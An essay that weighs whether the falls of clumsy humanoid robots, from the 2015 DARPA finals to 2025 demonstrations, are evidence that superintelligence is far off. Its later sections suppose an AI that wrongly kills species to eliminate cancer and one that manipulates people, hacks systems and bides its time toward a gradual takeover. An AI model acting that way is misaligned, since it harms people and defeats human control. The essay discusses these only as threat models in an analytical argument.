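Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, while the company was still under contract to DARPA. Google said it would honour existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor. SoftBank, the company behind Pepper, agreed to buy Boston Dynamics in 2017, and the South Korean carmaker Hyundai took control in 2021. The firm that had built DARPA's humanoids passed to owners who mainly wanted to sell machines to businesses.

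In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot manufacturers promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to look into customers' intended uses where possible. The promise is voluntary, and the companies said they did not object to the technologies that governments already use for defence. An army could still buy an unarmed robot to carry supplies or inspect a building, which is roughly the kind of work the robots in Pomona were being tested for.

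Foundation, a San Francisco start-up that did not sign, builds a humanoid called Phantom and openly offers it for military work. TIME reported in early 2026 that the company held research contracts worth $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and had sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, at first to support reconnaissance. Novak's prediction that descendants of the Pomona robots would appear on battlefields has begun to come true, though on a very small scale. Most of the ground robots that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded in Ukraine run on wheels or tracks.

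## What clumsy robots say about superintelligence

O'Connell notes that the press usually illustrates warnings about the dangers of AI with an image from the Terminator films of a killer robot with a titanium skull and cruel red eyes. The real humanoids in Pomona had trouble with doors, which can make the warnings seem as fanciful as the pictures.

### Three predicted futures

The transhumanists O'Connell had interviewed all told him that robots were the future, but what they said left room for three quite different futures:

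- People become robots by uploading their minds into machines more capable than the bodies of primates.
- People live among ever more advanced machines and hand over a growing share of their work and autonomy.
- Machines make people obsolete and eventually replace the species.

These predictions depend on robots having different abilities. Uploading is attractive only if the new body is better than the old one, and in 2015 the new body might have been something like Running Man, which took ten minutes to reach a doorknob. According to getAbstract, O'Connell was amused to hear robot designers speculate about arms with twice as many joints as a human's. Handing work over to machines only requires them to do particular jobs well, and many jobs don't require legs. Machines that replaced humanity would eventually have to run mines and power stations by themselves, but they could become dangerous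 long before that.

O'Connell worried about his son's career because he expected machines to take over human work. He calls total automation the ultimate dream of techno-capitalism, and he wondered which jobs would still exist in twenty years, or about 2035. In 2017 he told The Millions that artificial intelligence "will come, I believe" and would displace huge numbers of workers, a crisis he considered inherent in the logic of capitalism.

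Software reached desk work first. The Irish Times column *AI has its strong points intelligence isn't one of them* (2024), probably by O'Connell, describes an app that transcribes interviews, a chore so tedious that it used to make the columnist want to give up writing. By 2024 the app also summarized the interviews and outlined them by theme. The columnist was delighted but uneasy, because other people earn a living from such work.

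### Two conclusions people draw from a fallen robot

Someone who watches a humanoid robot fall over can conclude that the killer robot in the newspaper misrepresents the machines of 2015. A stronger conclusion would be that superintelligence must be far off, since machines cannot even open doors.

The weak conclusion is plainly true. No robot at the finals could have hunted anyone down, and most of the two-legged ones fell over on their own. The strong conclusion is about a different kind of machine, but the two are easy to confuse. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), a New York Times preview of the finals, begins with warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Markoff replies "Not so fast" and presents the contest as a reality check. He claims only that no Terminator will cause havoc any time soon, which is the weak conclusion. But the print headline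 was "A Reality Check for A.I.", and Hawking had been talking about "full artificial intelligence", with or without a body.

The public made the same leap after the finals. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars who was in Pomona, wrote for Robohub that most reactions to the video of the falls included declarations that nobody needed to fear robot overlords just yet. In *Why Robots Won't Be Taking Over the World Anytime Soon*, Kobie described a parade of robots at a 2023 conference in London. All the humanoids rolled on wheels, and at least one person walked behind every robot, usually with something like a games controller. Kobie observes that people fear a takeover by machines that mostly can't do more than walk a few steps without instructions, which is a good reason not to fear those particular machines.

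O'Connell does not seem to have drawn the strong conclusion that clumsy robots mean superintelligence is far off. getAbstract's summary comes closest to suggesting that he did, since it says he reminds readers how much trouble robots have with doors and cars, but it attributes no forecast to him. The conclusion that reviewers quote from the chapter is that people are "mere machines", which is not about when superintelligence will arrive. He also believes that AI will come, which makes it less likely that the robots had reassured him.

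O'Connell expresses his doubts about the end of the world before he gets to Pomona, so the robots' falls can't have caused them. When he asks himself in the book whether he is worried, he answers yes and no. The warnings appealed to his fatalism, and he was fascinated by the thought that people might be about to build a machine that could wipe them out. But he didn't believe it, for reasons he put down to temperament rather than argument.

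### The strong conclusion, step by step

The argument from clumsy robots to distant superintelligence needs three premises:

1. The best robots of 2015 could not reliably open a door.
2. Opening a door is easier than the intellectual work a superintelligence would do, so a machine that fails at doors must be even further from doing that work.
3. Progress is slow enough that such a large gap means a long wait.

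People who also conclude that there is nothing to fear need a fourth premise, that an AI could do serious harm only through a robot body.

The claim about doors is fair, if a little harsh on the teams that finished the course. The problem is the assumption that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was relatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard, or perhaps impossible, to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox. DARPA used almost the same benchmark for its trials 25 years later.

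The usual explanation is evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and their brains do it so well that people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard. So how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that can do it. Children learn to walk before they learn to play chess, but a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, eighteen years before the robots fell over in Pomona.

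Nicole Clark came close to stating the paradox in the Los Angeles Review of Books when she wrote that the robots were horrible at basic perception and movement even though their computing power "easily outstrips the intelligence of man". The quoted claim is overstated, because fast arithmetic is not the same as intelligence, and in 2015 no computer could reason about an unfamiliar problem as well as an ordinary adult.

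The robots' lack of reasoning supports the strong conclusion better than their poor balance does. Gill Pratt told Markoff that machine perception had made extraordinary progress in five years, but that there had been little progress in "cognition", the higher-level processes a robot needs to plan for itself. Without a person, he said, the machines could do almost nothing. If software in 2015 could not work out how to get through a mock disaster site, it was presumably a long way from outthinking the human race.

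The robots' inability to plan, rather than their falls, was reasonable evidence about the software of 2015. A robot with perfect balance and no ability to plan would have looked much more impressive but provided the same evidence about superintelligence. The state of planning software in 2015 was also little indication of how quickly it would improve.

In *Mark O'Connell*, an interview with his publisher, Penguin Random House, O'Connell complained that transhumanists tend to equate intelligence with computational power and value it above everything else. On a broader view of intelligence, a creature that cannot handle a doorknob lacks an important part of it. That may well be right about human beings, but an AI that was brilliant at science and strategy and hopeless with doorknobs would be equally dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

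### Dangers that need no robot body

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom O'Connell met, and Nick Bostrom both worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal very competently. O'Connell gives an example, which Clark quotes, in which someone asks a massively powerful AI to eliminate cancer. The AI works out that the surest way is to destroy every species in which cells could divide uncontrollably, and it does so before anyone notices the mistake.

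This story doesn't require a robot that can climb stairs, but it also leaves out how the machine kills anyone, which is a real gap. Bostrom tries to fill it in *Superintelligence* by suggesting that an AI could manipulate people, break into computer systems or invent new technology, and so get people to do the physical work it couldn't do itself. Whether such plans would work is open to dispute, but a sceptic would have to show that persuasion and hacking would fail, and videos of falling robots aren't evidence of that.

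Clumsy robots do offer one kind of reassurance. An AI runs on electricity and on chips that break, so as long as only people can maintain power stations and factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. A competent AI would presumably account for this and keep people alive until it had better robots. Clumsy robots are therefore reassuring about sudden extinction, but much less so about a gradual loss of control, which is closer to the future in which people hand over their work and autonomy.

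Russell complained to O'Connell that the media sensationalised this research. O'Connell had little sympathy, since the claims themselves were "about as sensational as it was possible for any claim to be". He is right that the end of humanity is hard to exaggerate. But a picture of the Terminator can still mislead, because it suggests that the danger lies in metal bodies and malice. Readers who believe this will feel safer when they see a robot fall off a flight of stairs.

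### Templeton and the driverless car

Templeton disputed the assumption that progress would be slow. In Robohub, he pointed to the trend since the trials of December 2013, where the robots hung from safety lines and operators controlled far more of what they did. Eighteen months later, the robots walked without a line and needed less help.

Templeton also said the robots looked so slow mostly because their operators were waiting for data. Once a robot was indoors, its operators had a permanent connection of only 9,600 bits per second, plus one-second bursts at about 300 megabits per second, sometimes thirty seconds apart. A single burst could carry as much data as the slow connection could in more than eight hours, so many teams gave an order and then waited for the next burst to see what had happened.

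Templeton called the contest a successor to DARPA's Grand Challenge, which "changed the world by giving us robocars". He did not spell out the comparison, but the first Grand Challenge race was a very poor guide to how driverless cars would perform in the second. In the desert race of March 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles along the 150-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course.

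The next stage took much longer. The Stanford team won in 2005, and its leader, Sebastian Thrun, went on to start Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. The company opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, fifteen years after the race. By spring 2025 its cars were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and according to Waymo's published safety analyses, they are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars have had trouble with unusual obstacles, and in May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 of them after several hit gates and chains.

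The comparison therefore supports Templeton only in part. It shows that a field can go from farce to success in under two years, but that a product can take another fifteen years to follow a successful demonstration. If humanoids kept to the same timetable after 2015, they would go on sale as useful general workers in about 2030. They may well take longer, since Thrun told Markoff that his team had had "a relatively easy task" and that the roboticists were doing "the hard stuff". A robot in a damaged building has to handle objects correctly, which a car mostly doesn't need to do because its main task is to avoid them.

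### Theorems and laundry

By late 2026, AI had done some of the intellectual work that the strong conclusion placed far in the future. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Two months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, enough for a gold medal. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

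None of this amounts to superintelligence, but the systems that did this work had never opened a door, so machines don't need to master doors before they can do difficult thinking.

Humanoid robots have improved since Pomona, but they still often fail in public. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) describes a Russian robot that walked on stage in Moscow, waved to about fifty reporters and collapsed. At China's humanoid games in August 2025, where 500 robots competed, one runner dropped out because its head had come off. During a controlled laundry demonstration, a robot from the American company Figure twice dropped a piece of clothing and failed to pick it up.

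Human operators are still involved in some of these failures, as they were in 2015. Tesla's Optimus knocked over some water bottles in Miami, raised its hands to its head and fell backwards. Viewers pointed out that the gesture looked like someone taking off a virtual reality headset, and Tesla has admitted to controlling the robot remotely at earlier events. The four robots in a Chinese boxing tournament also had human operators.

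A list of falls is a biased sample, as the compilation from Pomona was. Companies publish their successes and the public shares the accidents, so neither shows how often robots fail in ordinary use. Some research is more encouraging. Disney's laboratory in Zurich taught a robot to land gently, a skill the two-legged robots of 2015 lacked, by rewarding it for soft landings in thousands of simulated falls. The researchers then tripped the real robot with a stick, and it survived a day of falls without noticeable damage.

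### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks hands are a bigger obstacle than legs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. He has a commercial interest, because his company sells warehouse robots on wheels, but he has been building humanoids since 1992.

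Brooks starts from the companies' own sales pitch. A humanoid is worth building only if it can do nearly any manual job, which requires human dexterity. Figure and Tesla hope to teach this mainly with videos of people at work, because learning from huge amounts of data succeeded for speech, images and language. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using methods they had developed to record and transmit sound, pictures and text for human use. Engineers have no comparable way to record and replay touch.

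The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. She could still see her hands, so a video of her movements would leave out much of what had made her quick.

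The experiment shows that touch helps a person who has always relied on it. It doesn't prove that a machine could never manage without touch, and the woman did eventually light the match. One reader answered Brooks with the example of language models. Many researchers had wrongly expected that a computer would have to experience the world before it could use language fluently. Brooks admits that the models' success surprised him too. Their success is the best reason to doubt his argument, because experience of the world seemed as essential then as touch does now.

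The same reader pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Language models learned from an internet full of text, and nobody has an equivalent supply of data on how to handle objects. Companies could also add touch. Brooks praises a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose members wear a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors, so that the robot collects tactile data while a person guides it. If companies adopt such methods, he could be right that video is not enough but wrong that progress will take decades.

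Brooks also advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, and he reckons its motors need at least eight times the energy to keep it upright. In a fall, that energy can swing a metal leg into a bystander. Disney's soft landings protect the robot, but not necessarily the person next to it. A reader who apparently works for the robot maker Agility told Brooks that a humanoid safe enough to work alongside people in industry was, by a conservative estimate, 24 months away. Brooks advised him not to expect it that soon.

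### O'Connell on AI since the book

O'Connell is now a newspaper columnist who often writes about AI, with little admiration. In 2025 the Irish Times ran his columns under headlines that called AI "a machine of exploitation" and compared writing an essay with ChatGPT to lifting weights with a forklift. In his 2024 column on transcription, he praised the software as a tool but argued that the industry had wildly oversold the underlying technology. He cited Google's new search summaries, which had recommended glue as a pizza ingredient and urine for kidney stones. He liked the suggestion that "applied statistics" would be a better name than artificial intelligence.

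Those errors were real and ridiculous, but like the falls in Pomona, they were a poor guide to what would come next. Thirteen months later, AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. People can still call the technology applied statistics, but the name no longer indicates what it cannot do.

In September 2026 he returned to the fear of extinction in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026). According to the article's summary, apocalyptic ideas feed the hype about AI and "serve the sector's abysmal hunger for investment capital". Editors often write such summaries, so the wording may not be his. In the book he blamed his disbelief on his own temperament, whereas the summary points to the interests of the people who issue the warnings.

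The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that tells investors its product could end the world is also telling them how powerful the product is. But a profitable warning can still be true, and profit is a poor explanation for some of the people in O'Connell's book. Nate Soares, for example, left a lucrative job at Google to work on the problem at a small non-profit institute.
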